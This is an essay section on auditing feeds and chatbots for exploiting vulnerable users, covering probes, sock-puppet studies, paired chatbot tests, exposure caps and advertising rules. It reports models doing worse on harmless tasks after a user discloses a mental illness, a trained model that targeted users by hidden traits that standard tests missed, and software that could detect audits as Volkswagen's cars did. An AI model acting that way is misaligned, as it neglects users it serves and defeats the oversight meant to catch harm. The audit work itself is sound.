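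To apply the test, an auditor lists the signs of a condition, such as irregular sleep or hopeless language, and checks which of them the company's data would capture. The auditor can then train a model to predict the condition from those data and try it on people outside the training set. If the model predicts better than chance, the data contain information about the condition, though the company's own system may not use it. If the model fails, a better one might still succeed. Data that don't reveal the condition now may also do so later, because a feed can show someone a sad clip and time the reaction. A large platform's data will almost always be enough to infer the condition, so the test is most useful for clearing small systems that record very little.

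### Comparing groups

An auditor can test for different treatment by running vulnerable users and other users through the same system and comparing the results. A difference does not by itself show that the system is exploiting a vulnerability. Strümke and colleagues describe software that predicts who will respond to an advert, and write that if it rates significantly more people with low impulse control as likely buyers, it is likely to be exploiting that weakness. But those people may have searched for more products, and software that bases its scores only on searches would also rate them higher.

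A fairer comparison is between people who have made the same explicit requests, such as searches, follows and likes on a video app, but differ in inferred vulnerability. If women with anorexia receive many more dieting videos than healthy women who have searched for them equally often, the searches cannot explain the difference. The Melbourne researchers came close to this comparison when they found that patients liked dieting videos only slightly more often than other users but received far more of them.

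However, the auditor should not match the groups on everything. A feed may respond to an eating disorder mainly through watch time. If the auditor compares only women who spent equally long on dieting videos, the difference between groups may vanish, and the audit will miss the feed's response to the disorder because matching has removed the behaviour that triggers it. If the auditor leaves watch time unmatched, a difference between groups shows that vulnerable people receive more of these videos, but not that the feed can distinguish them from enthusiasts.

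Strümke and colleagues suggest training a separate model, which they call model C, to identify vulnerable users when nobody knows who they are. The auditor then checks whether the system treats the people model C flags differently. Errors in model C weaken this test. Suppose distress videos make up 40% of depressed users' feeds and 10% of everyone else's. If model C is as good as the moderately accurate classifier in the earlier example, 21% of flagged users and 5% of unflagged users are depressed. Distress videos will then make up about 16% of flagged users' feeds and 11% of unflagged users' feeds. The auditor would measure a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 30, and might dismiss it as unimportant.

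Existing software for detecting racial or sexual bias also compares groups, but it is hard to adapt to vulnerability targeting. The law lists the groups it protects, whereas many mental health conditions, according to Strümke and colleagues, have no clear set of diagnostic features. The usual corrections for bias also work best on small differences between groups, so they would do little if most of the people an advert reached were vulnerable.

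### Probing the model's internals

A concept probe tests whether a model has learned an internal representation of a vulnerability. The auditor feeds the model the records of people with and without, say, low impulse control, and saves the activations, which are the numbers the model's internal layers produce for each person. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two groups from the activations alone. Its accuracy on new people indicates how much information about impulse control the activations contain. As a check, the auditor can shuffle the labels and retrain the classifier. If it still seems to work, it must be fitting chance patterns in the data.

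Strümke and colleagues think auditors can assume that the model uses the representation if it appears in a late layer or throughout the model. But models sometimes keep information that their task does not require. Beková and Alves cite research that calls this "overlearning". For example, a feed might represent late-night viewing because people prefer shorter clips at bedtime. A probe for depression could succeed on that representation, even if the feed used it only to choose the length of clips and never their subject.

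A probe therefore shows that information is present, but the auditor has to change the representation to find out whether the model uses it. One way is to find the pattern of activations that separates the groups, remove it from the model's representation of a user, and run the ranking again. If the order of the videos stays the same, the pattern didn't affect the ranking. If videos about hopelessness drop from the top of the feed, the model was using something in the pattern, but not necessarily depression, because the pattern might also reflect night shifts or a taste for slow films. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

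### Crediting the features

Attribution methods estimate how much each feature of a user's record contributed to a prediction. One popular method, SHAP, averages a feature's contribution over the different orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a clip about hopelessness scores 10 for a typical user. Knowing only that a user watches late at night raises the score to 14, knowing only that she replays sad clips raises it to 12, and knowing both raises it to 20. Late viewing adds 4 points if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 6. Replays add 2 points if they are added first and 6 if they are added second, so their average contribution is 4.

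A psychologist can then judge whether the features with the most credit are signs of a vulnerability, though a model might give weight to late viewing only because night workers like long videos. Attribution can also miss a vulnerability when the signs of it are spread across many features. If 200 features are each weakly related to depression, each may get too little credit for an auditor to notice, although together they may determine what the user sees.

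Probes and attribution normally require access to the model, which companies rarely give outsiders. So most independent auditors can only compare what the system shows to different people.

### Test accounts, donated records and Article 40

Auditors outside a company have three main ways of making that comparison.

| Way in | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet accounts | Auditors control everything the account does | Real illness, and the variety of real behaviour |
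| Data donation | Real people, who can also answer a clinical questionnaire | People who do not volunteer, and the system's own predictions |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Internal records of what a platform showed to whom | Users' diagnoses, and services too small for the rules |

Sock puppets also avoid using anyone's private data. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used them partly for this reason.

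The audit closest to the subject is Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi's study of TikTok, *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026). They ran 30 new accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". After that, the accounts only watched videos. A language model classified each video as it appeared, and the software either stayed with mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, skipped them after about 7 seconds, or watched all videos for about the same time. None of the accounts followed anyone or pressed like.

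Mental health videos came to fill about 45% of the feeds of accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% for accounts that skipped them, and 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike. Watch time alone led to very different feeds for accounts that had made the same searches. This experiment directly demonstrates the importance of passive signals, which the Melbourne researchers could only infer. The wording of the search hardly affected the number of mental health videos, but it did affect their content. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress got the reverse. Every group received some potentially harmful videos.

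The scripts that make this evidence strong also cause its main weakness. A bot that lingers on videos about depression imitates interest in the subject but isn't depressed, so Jamie and colleagues cannot show that TikTok distinguishes interest from depression. They ran only five accounts for each of the six combinations of search and behaviour. The software needed 7 seconds to classify a video, so even the accounts that avoided the subject stayed on those videos longer than someone who flicks past in one second, which may have kept some of the videos coming. The language model's labels are also rough. Checked against a human's labels for 100 videos, they scored 65% for spotting harmful ones, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

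The feeds of two new accounts can also diverge by chance. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) deals with this by cloning TikTok accounts after a shared initial run, so the copies have the same history when auditors test different feed controls on them. The paper also cautions that a control can have a measurable effect that is still much smaller than users expect, a caution that applies to most audits.

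Data donation lets auditors study real users instead of sock puppets. Participants can fill in a clinical questionnaire and hand over their records, as they did for Sehgal and colleagues, so that the auditor knows both their symptoms and what the system showed them. But few people complete the process. In the TikTok study of compulsive use, about 7% of the people surveyed supplied usable records. Those who donate may be healthier, or more worried about their own use, than those who do not. Donated records also include the items shown in the feed but not those left out, so an auditor cannot tell from them what someone would have seen without the vulnerability.

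Article 40 is meant to open the platforms' own records, and Ohme and Seiling describe two routes to them. Article 40(12) covers publicly available data, while Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data, such as exposure logs and recommendation metrics, through national regulators. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. An exposure log covering millions of people would avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. Researchers would also like the results of platforms' internal experiments, which might already show how a change in ranking affected different kinds of users.

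The route to non-public data has so far produced very little. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application the following February for failing five of seven conditions, including proof of independence from commercial interests. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Regulators had still approved none by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarized in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Weller added that researchers must apply separately for each platform, and that platforms' catalogues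 of their data remain superficial. Applicants therefore have to guess what data a company holds before requesting it.

Public data can also be hard to get. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August, and according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, it must comply with the same regime by January 2027. These rules would still not cover a smaller companion app, however vulnerable its users were.

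Large platforms publish yearly risk assessments and pay outside auditors to check their compliance, but these are a poor substitute for independent access. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. An auditor can still use the assessments to see what a company considers a risk. Google, for example, has added unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI by people thinking about suicide to the risks it lists.

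### Paired conversations

Chatbots are easier to audit than feeds because an auditor can send the same request twice and change only the saved notes about the user. For example, the auditor might ask "Should I put £200 on tonight's match?" once with notes describing a man who bets twice a year, and once with notes describing a man who has lost his savings and wants to stop. Replies vary by chance, so the auditor repeats each version many times. The auditor also hides the notes from the graders, who might judge the same reply more harshly if they knew about the man's losses.

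Some differences between the replies are desirable. A chatbot that warns only the second man about gambling is using his vulnerability to protect him. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences count as harm, such as more encouragement to bet or more attempts to prolong the conversation.

The best-matched pairs come from *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study of when chatbots refer people to professional help. The researchers wrote 100 short accounts in the voice of people with signs of depression or anxiety, and paired each with a neutral account of the same events. In one pair, both people enjoy time with friends for half the week, but for the rest of it one likes to work and the other feels low and can barely force a smile. The same message about a symptom can follow either account, so any consistent difference in the reply must come from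 what the person said earlier. In a separate part of the study, with 840 messages and eight models, referrals rose sharply between no symptom and a mild one, but models differed widely in how they responded to more severe symptoms.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether disclosing a mental health condition changes how models carry out tasks for a user. The models were given 176 tasks, in harmless and harmful versions. Some prompts had no description of the user, some began with a few lines about an ordinary job and hobbies, and some added "I have a mental health condition" to those lines. On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average score was 62.3% without a description, 55.7% with the ordinary one and 51.9% with the disclosure. Without the ordinary description as a control, an auditor would have attributed the whole 10.4-point drop to the disclosure,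 when 6.6 points of it came from adding a description.

The disclosure also tended to make models less willing to carry out harmful tasks, though the effects were modest and not consistently reliable. If the results from these imaginary users hold for real ones, people who mention a mental illness may get less help with harmless work even when nobody is exploiting them, which is a reason to audit for neglect as well as manipulation. The tasks did not involve wellbeing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the models would respond to a request for comfort or advice.

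In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Each user also had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or permission to do something risky. The researchers ran 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots, all of which are now old models. Another model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Ratings were highest with users vulnerable to psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Average ratings ranged from almost 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to much higher for Grok 4. Newer versions of a chatbot generally did better than older ones, except for Grok.

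Simulated healthy users with the same six aims got replies that were significantly less concerning. They are a useful control, but the comparison is not strictly matched because the two kinds of user wrote different messages. A user in a manic state who wants to invest everything tonight gives a chatbot more chances to say something dangerous than a healthy user with a question about savings. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

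Weilnhammer and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They regenerated the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, once after the user's original message and once after a calmer version. The calmer message led to a much safer reply. In another test, replacing the chatbot's own bad reply with a safer one also made its next five replies somewhat safer. These results show that a single message can change the course of a conversation. However, neither experiment tested targeting, because neither changed what the chatbot knew about the user.

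Grading is a weak point in all such work. Across 488 ratings by clinicians, the automated judge's scores correlated with those of individual clinicians at 0.49, while two clinicians rating the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a clinician, but clinicians disagree considerably about what is concerning. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion apps, tries to make such judgements more precise by classifying each reply together with the disclosure it answers. The disclosure matters because "That makes sense" is a kind reply to someone who feels tired but a dangerous one to someone who thinks his neighbours are poisoning him.

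Paired tests can also miss targeting if they vary the wrong cue. Williams and colleagues tested a trained model on two almost identical users whose notes differed only in their character traits, and it gave them very different advice. But an auditor who varied only mentions of illness would have cleared the version of the model that targeted people by their favourite colour. Standard tests missed the targeting for a similar reason. Williams and colleagues conclude that a reliable check has to use the kind of conversations the model was trained on, which only the developer has.

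### Finding a harmful 2%

Even a developer with every conversation on file can miss the problem by sampling badly. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, half of their conversations are harmful, and no other users have harmful conversations. A random sample of 1,000 conversations, each from a different user, will include about 20 with vulnerable users, of which about 10 will be harmful. If the auditor instead samples 500 conversations with vulnerable users and 500 with others, about 250 will be harmful, all of them with vulnerable users.

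| Sample of 1,000 conversations | With vulnerable users | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 10 |
| 500 vulnerable and 500 other users | 500 | 250 |
| 500 flagged and 500 unflagged by a moderately accurate classifier | 27 | 14 |

An auditor could easily overlook the ten harmful conversations in the random sample. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations as harmful, there will also be about 10 false alarms, and the auditor may attribute all 20 to occasional mistakes. In the divided sample, the same grader would mark about 250 conversations with vulnerable users and 5 with the others. However, the divided sample exaggerates how common the harm is, since a quarter of its conversations are harmful, compared with 1% on the platform as a whole.

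The last row of the table shows why the labels have to be good. So few of the users such a classifier flags are vulnerable that dividing the sample by its flags is hardly better than sampling at random.

### Who should hold the labels

An effective audit needs a reliable list of vulnerable people, which a dishonest advertiser would also want to buy. The list could leak, or a court could order its disclosure. Strümke and colleagues consider datasets that label people's vulnerabilities too risky to justify the likely gain. Yet they defend developing models such as model C, arguing that a hidden ability to identify vulnerable people is more dangerous than an openly studied one. These positions are hard to reconcile, because training model C on real people requires the same labels. They also leave open who should build such models and whether a trained model is itself sensitive data.

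Instead of real patients' data, auditors can use synthetic data generated from psychological descriptions of a condition. This exposes nobody's diagnosis, and the auditor can produce as many cases as the test requires. But a synthetic patient shows only the signs that its creator thought of. An auditor may invent a depressed man who writes about hopelessness at 3 a.m., and miss that a real one might ask about back pain and stop replying to his friends. Weilnhammer and colleagues had psychiatrists develop their profiles, and clinicians found most of the conversations plausible, but that doesn't prove real patients write that way. Synthetic profiles suit paired tests of chatbots, where the auditor needs to know exactly what differs between two cases. They are much less convincing for feeds, which respond to weeks of small actions that nobody knows how to invent.

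Patients who agree to take part can supply data on real behaviour. A hospital could keep their diagnoses, collect their donated viewing records, and publish only comparisons between groups, so the platform never learned who was in the study. Consent for one audit is also far more specific than a ticked box in an app's terms. However, small samples limit what these studies can show. The Melbourne study had 42 patients, enough to reveal a large difference in their feeds but too few to examine men, older people or rare conditions separately. People too ill to volunteer would be missing.

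A regulator could keep its own secret set of tests and run them on each company's system. Secrecy matters because developers can tune a model to a published test, deliberately or not. The regulator could also require access to the model's internals, which would let it combine paired tests with probes. But a regulator that held mental health records would be a tempting target for hackers, and some patients would trust it less than a hospital. It would be safer for the regulator to hold synthetic tests and leave real diagnoses with clinicians.

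A company's software might also detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A feed could do something similar by accident if, for example, it treated accounts that never like posts as probable bots. Regulators could guard against this by comparing their results with records donated by real users, who behave in ways that scripts don't anticipate.

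## Limits on what a personalization system may optimize

Suppose an audit finds that a video feed shows distress videos almost entirely to vulnerable users. The company could delete the data that reveal who is vulnerable, change what the ranking system optimizes, limit how many such videos anyone sees, or give users better controls.

### Removing sensitive inputs

The simplest rule forbids a system to use data about mental health. This stops advertisers from targeting people labelled "depressed", but software can still infer depression from other data. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, describes how YouTube's auditors checked the ban on adverts that use sensitive data. They relied on an approved list of targeting options, none of which used such data. Checking the list can't establish whether the system infers health conditions from ordinary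 data.

Ordinary data usually contain substitutes for whatever a company deletes. Suppose that 10% of users are depressed, and that late viewing, replaying sad clips and skipping comedy are each twice as common among them as among other users. If the three habits are otherwise unrelated, someone with all of them has a 47% chance of being depressed. Deleting one habit from the data lowers the estimate to 31%, and deleting two lowers it to 18%, still well above the 10% rate among all users. Real habits overlap, so deleting one often removes even less information.

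In the earlier watch-time example, the platform has no sensitive label to delete. It records only how many seconds each user spends on each video, and it needs those numbers to rank everything else. It could ignore watch time only for distress videos, but it would first have to identify them, and once it had, it could show fewer of them instead.

Advertisers can also target people using information they already hold about them. Cox (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email*, reports that adverts in ChatGPT can target people by phone number and email address. In principle, a shop that knows which customers buy sleep aids could show them adverts even if OpenAI had deleted everything it knew about their sleep.

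### Penalizing changes in what users want

An engagement objective rewards a feed equally for satisfying people's existing tastes and for changing them to tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to change people's preferences. They propose estimating such changes before releasing a recommender and penalizing the unwanted ones during training.

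Their method starts with records of what users saw and what they chose. A model learns from these how preferences change, then simulates how the same users would change under a new recommender. The researchers compare the result with "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust. They use two: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the recommendations were random. With equal weights, the new training goal is

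score = engagement(current) + engagement(initial) + engagement(random)

The three terms measure how well the chosen items suit the preferences the user has at that point, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. An item that appeals to the user only because the feed has changed their preferences scores high on the first term and low on the other two.

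The researchers tested this on simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences that their earlier selves would not have shared. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement was only 8% lower than with the recommender that maximized immediate engagement. The researchers deliberately built a setting in which manipulation increases engagement, so these figures aren't estimates of how much engagement a real platform would lose.

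Deciding which preference shifts are bad is harder. If a woman already has anorexia when she opens an account, her initial preferences may include dieting videos. The penalty would then favour a feed that kept showing her those videos, and could count against a feed that increased her interest in other subjects. Random recommendations do not provide a standard of health either. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, and that a system should not try to freeze people's preferences.

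The penalty would also not apply in the watch-time example, because the vulnerable 5% are drawn to distress videos from the start and the feed only supplies those videos. It is better suited to a case like that of a man who came for football highlights and gradually developed a taste for betting tips. Even then, a company that profits from betting adverts should not decide whether his new taste is acceptable.

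### Ranking by considered judgement

A platform could instead ask users what they want and give their answers more weight than their clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. A model learns to predict these ratings, and the ranking system moves videos up or down accordingly. When Meta's older rules for guessing interests classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this to 63.2%.

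In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. A platform can therefore ask people what they want without losing engagement. But a video can match someone's interests even if, on reflection, they would not judge it good for them. A woman with anorexia, for example, could truthfully give a dieting video 5 out of 5. Meta also counted users' return to the app as a success, so a ranking that helped people leave would have looked like a failure.

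*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a ranking based on values instead of engagement. The ranking reordered posts from participants' "For You" timelines on Twitter by a specified value. The 141 participants saw the reordered feed beside the ordinary one, without labels, and had to pick the one ranked by that value. The test is useful because a choice between values means little if users can't see the difference, but it doesn't measure whether the reordered feed is better for them.

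*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that comes closer to relying on users' considered judgement. Users write down what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension asks brief questions as they scroll. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it suggests avoiding the subject. It then simulates viewing behaviour to retrain YouTube's recommendations, and adds or removes videos itself.

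In a ten-day study of 15 people, 49.3% of the videos in Compass users' feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% for a group that could state preferences but had to do so on their own initiative. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the other group 0.14 times. The groups were tiny and the study didn't measure mental health, but the contrast suggests that people need reminders to refine their preferences as well as settings for doing so.

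A person's considered judgement is also less reliable when an illness affects it. Someone with an eating disorder may want weight-loss videos even after careful thought. Someone with a gambling problem may give opposite answers before and after a loss, so a platform would have to decide which answer to follow.

### A ceiling on risky videos

An exposure cap does not require anyone to work out what a user really wants. The platform may pursue engagement, but only within a limit:

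maximize average engagement

subject to: (risky videos shown to a user) / (all videos shown to that user) ≤ c, for every user

In the watch-time example, the personalized feed showed the vulnerable 5% only distress videos, which they watched for 26 seconds each instead of 20. With c set at 10%, these users' average watch time becomes 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.6 seconds. Everyone else still averages 20 because their feeds had no distress videos. The overall average falls from 20.3 to 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 20.6 = 20.03 seconds, a loss of about 1.3%.

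The cap would lower the personalized feed's average from 20.3 seconds to 20.03. The company would hardly notice that loss, but it is nine-tenths of what personalization had gained over the unpersonalized feed, which averaged 20 seconds. The team that built the personalized ranking would see most of its success disappear and might well oppose the cap.

The words "for every user" are essential because a platform-wide ceiling of 10% would allow the feed it was meant to prevent. If everybody watches the same number of videos, distress videos make up only 5% of all those shown on the uncapped platform. A percentage limit also does little for someone who watches 600 videos in an evening, since 10% would still be 60 distress videos.

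The limit on how much of a feed one category of video can fill should vary by category. In the Melbourne study, pro-eating-disorder videos made up 20% of the worst-affected participant's feed and 0.3% of the median participant's. A 10% ceiling would have halved the worst-affected participant's exposure and left the median participant's unchanged. For videos that glorify starvation, the ceiling should be zero or close to it. It should be higher for ordinary dieting videos, because most people can watch them safely.

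The cap also depends on software that can recognize risky videos. If the software misses some distress videos, the system will rank them as ordinary ones, and because they hold a vulnerable user's attention for 26 seconds, it will put them at the top of the other 90% of her feed. Even a fairly accurate classifier could therefore fail if it misses enough videos to replace the ones the cap keeps out.

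A cap would deprive some people in recovery of videos that help them. Suppose a woman recovering from anorexia watches 1,000 videos a month, including 300 recovery videos she finds helpful. If the platform puts all eating disorder videos in one category, a 10% cap would remove 200 of those 300. Most patients would lose less, since recovery videos made up only about 2% of the average feed in Melbourne, but the cap would hurt those who relied on them most. Exempting recovery videos would not solve the problem, because many of them are harmful as well as helpful.

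A reasonable compromise is to limit what the feed recommends unasked, and leave searches and followed accounts alone. The woman in recovery could still watch the people who help her, but she would have to know whom to look for. In a relapse, she could search for harmful videos just as easily. The limit also wouldn't have helped the woman who learned about her ADHD from videos she had never thought to search for.

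### Whether the "not interested" button works

TikTok's "not interested" button worked well in a controlled test, although users have complained that it does nothing. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* trained test accounts to receive cooking videos, then had copies of those accounts respond to the videos in different ways. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested". That 4.75% was not significantly different from the share for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

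The accounts that pressed the button watched each cooking video first, so TikTok evidently gave the button more weight than watch time. The real button had a much stronger effect than the hypothetical one in the watch-time example, at least when an account pressed it on every video about the subject.

The effect did not always last. The researchers repeated the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, then had some accounts start watching the subject again. The videos returned in significant numbers in 5 of the 15 runs after accounts had pressed "not interested", and in 11 after they had only skipped the videos. Sports betting videos returned least often, but they did return once even after accounts had pressed "not interested".

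These results are compatible with the reports of the women who said the button had failed them. A test account can press the button repeatedly without fatigue or a compulsion to keep watching. TikTok also hides the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so some users may never find it. Someone with a compulsion who does find it has to keep using it against a strong impulse and avoid later lapses, so the people who most need the control may be the least able to use it.

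Users also can't explain much by pressing a button on one video. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports interviews with 15 people about unwanted recommendations. One watched horror videos during the day but hated getting them at night. Another had searched for adult products once, out of curiosity, and kept seeing them afterwards. Pressing "Not interested" can't tell the system that the first person objects only at night or that the second was only curious, but a written instruction could.

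Controls would be more useful if people could set them in advance. On a calm afternoon, a user might set a low limit on dieting videos, with a day's delay before any increase took effect. The delay would prevent her from raising the limit immediately on a bad evening, but still let her change her mind.

### Limits on a chatbot's training and memory

A chatbot that learns from users' approval needs a limit on which behaviors that approval can reinforce. One technique that Gârbacea discusses splits the training reward into a universal part and a personal part.

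In the earlier gambling example, the universal score might be 7 for frank advice and 2 for encouragement to gamble. If the user's own ratings could move either score by no more than 2 points, encouragement could never rise above 4 and frank advice could never fall below 5. The chatbot could still learn that he likes short answers and jokes, because the universal score would not penalize them heavily. But this limit protects him only if the universal score reflects the harm, and the filter in the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues did not always detect harm.

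Companies can also limit what a chatbot remembers about a user's mental health. When OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details such as health information unless users asked it to. The audit by Zaman and Hoque found that some symptoms got into memory anyway. Deleting such a note should work better than deleting one signal from a feed, because the chatbot reads the note directly. But even after a note about depression is deleted, others such as "off work since March" and "has stopped seeing friends" can still suggest it.

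Forgetting everything would sometimes be dangerous. A chatbot that remembers a user's past overdose may be more careful when he asks about medicine. A sensible default would be to use a disclosure only in the conversation where it occurs, unless the user agrees to save it. Saved disclosures should also expire, so that a bad fortnight doesn't become a permanent description of the user. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* mentions a Temporary Chat mode that neither uses nor updates memory, but a person in distress has to think to turn it on before typing.

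The clearest case for acting on a vulnerability is a crisis, and a chatbot can respond to one without a stored profile when someone says in the conversation that they intend to harm themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for its predecessor. The company ran these tests itself, and they measured the models' replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

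The right response also depends on how likely the system is to be right. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 799 million users. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly. Asking those 8 million people whether they are safe and giving them a helpline number would be a nuisance. A company should require much stronger evidence before alerting the police or a user's family, which would be a serious intrusion.

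### Keeping disclosures out of advertising

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for users on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an extension to 31 European countries in August. The company initially promised, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that adverts could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

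In April OpenAI ended its default block on adverts near medical, legal and financial advice but kept adverts out of sensitive personal conversations, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The company changed its rules four times in five months. A company can loosen a voluntary safeguard whenever it likes, which is a good reason not to rely on such safeguards alone.

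The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* prohibits adverts in conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, significant mental health distress, grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. It also bans gambling adverts and keeps other adverts out of discussions about gambling, so a recovering gambler who asks ChatGPT about tonight's odds should see none. Health adverts may not exploit body image or distress.

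The rules leave room for judgement, since a passing reference to a sensitive subject may not be enough to block an advert. If the woman who lost her husband in the spring asks where to go on holiday alone, and mentions why, she might still see an advert for a hotel. That seems acceptable, but an advert for a medium who claims to contact the dead would not be. It would be hard to write a rule about conversations that allowed only the hotel advert, so limits on what advertisers can sell are also necessary.

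Outsiders can't easily check whether the placement rules work. The marketing company SE Ranking found adverts on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts it sent to ChatGPT. But Search Engine Journal points out that these were commercial queries, so the figure doesn't show whether adverts appeared in the personal conversations that the rules protect.

A rule about advert placement also covers only the conversation in which the advert would appear. If a user leaves personalized adverts and memory switched on, OpenAI may use memories and recent chats to choose adverts in other conversations. OpenAI says advertisers never receive those chats or any sensitive information. But an advert can still exploit a disclosure the advertiser never sees if the software that selects the advert has access to it. A complete safeguard would keep mental-health disclosures out of advert selection in every later conversation.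 Users can switch off personalization, but they will still see adverts based on the current chat.

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to help personalize posts and adverts, but said it would not use conversations about health to choose adverts. This promise would not by itself stop a conversation about health from affecting the posts in a feed.

### Protecting everyone or protecting the vulnerable

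To protect only vulnerable users, a company has to infer which users are vulnerable. OpenAI already makes a similar inference when it withholds adverts from users it believes are under 18. Its age estimate draws on users' usual hours of use, their habits over time and the general topics they discuss. The same kinds of data can reveal depression. A limit that applies to everyone avoids the inference but also restricts people who don't need protection.

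Suppose a platform has 1,000 users: 50 are vulnerable to distress videos, 100 others enjoy sad films and documentaries, and the remaining 850 never watch such videos. The company could cap distress videos for everyone, or only for people flagged by the moderately accurate classifier from the earlier example, which finds 70% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 30% of the rest.

| | Cap for everyone | Cap for flagged users |
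|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users protected | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Film lovers restricted | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| People labelled vulnerable | 0 | 320 |

The targeted cap spares 70 film lovers a minor annoyance, but it leaves 15 vulnerable people unprotected. It also creates a list of 320 users labelled vulnerable, 285 of them wrongly, and this list carries the same risks as an auditor's list. In practice, the targeted cap would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because film lovers watch much the same videos as vulnerable users and a classifier would flag more than 30% of them.

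A cap for everyone also changes only the feeds in which the ranking has begun to concentrate on a risky subject, so the 850 people whose feeds would never reach the cap are unaffected. It reaches most of the people who need it without anyone having to decide who they are. It would also protect the insomniac at 3 a.m., who has no diagnosis for the system to infer.

The best argument for targeting protections at particular users is that people differ in how much protection they need. A woman with severe anorexia might be safest seeing almost no dieting or exercise videos. Applying the same limit to everyone would ruin a marathon runner's feed and deprive people with diabetes of useful advice. Targeting also lets a system offer help, such as the number of a local clinic, that would be pointless for most users.

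Letting users choose a stricter limit themselves would provide much of this benefit without secret inference. They could ask for fewer videos about weight without disclosing a diagnosis. Few people will look for such a setting, but the Compass study suggests that prompts can help. The platform could offer the choice to anyone who has just watched 15 dieting videos in a row, whether they are a patient or a runner, and keep no record of why they accepted.

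The evidence therefore favours moderate limits for everyone, stricter limits for people who ask for them, and inferring vulnerability only where delay could be fatal. Someone who writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight needs a response, and the company can respond to that message without adding their name to a list its advertising system can read.
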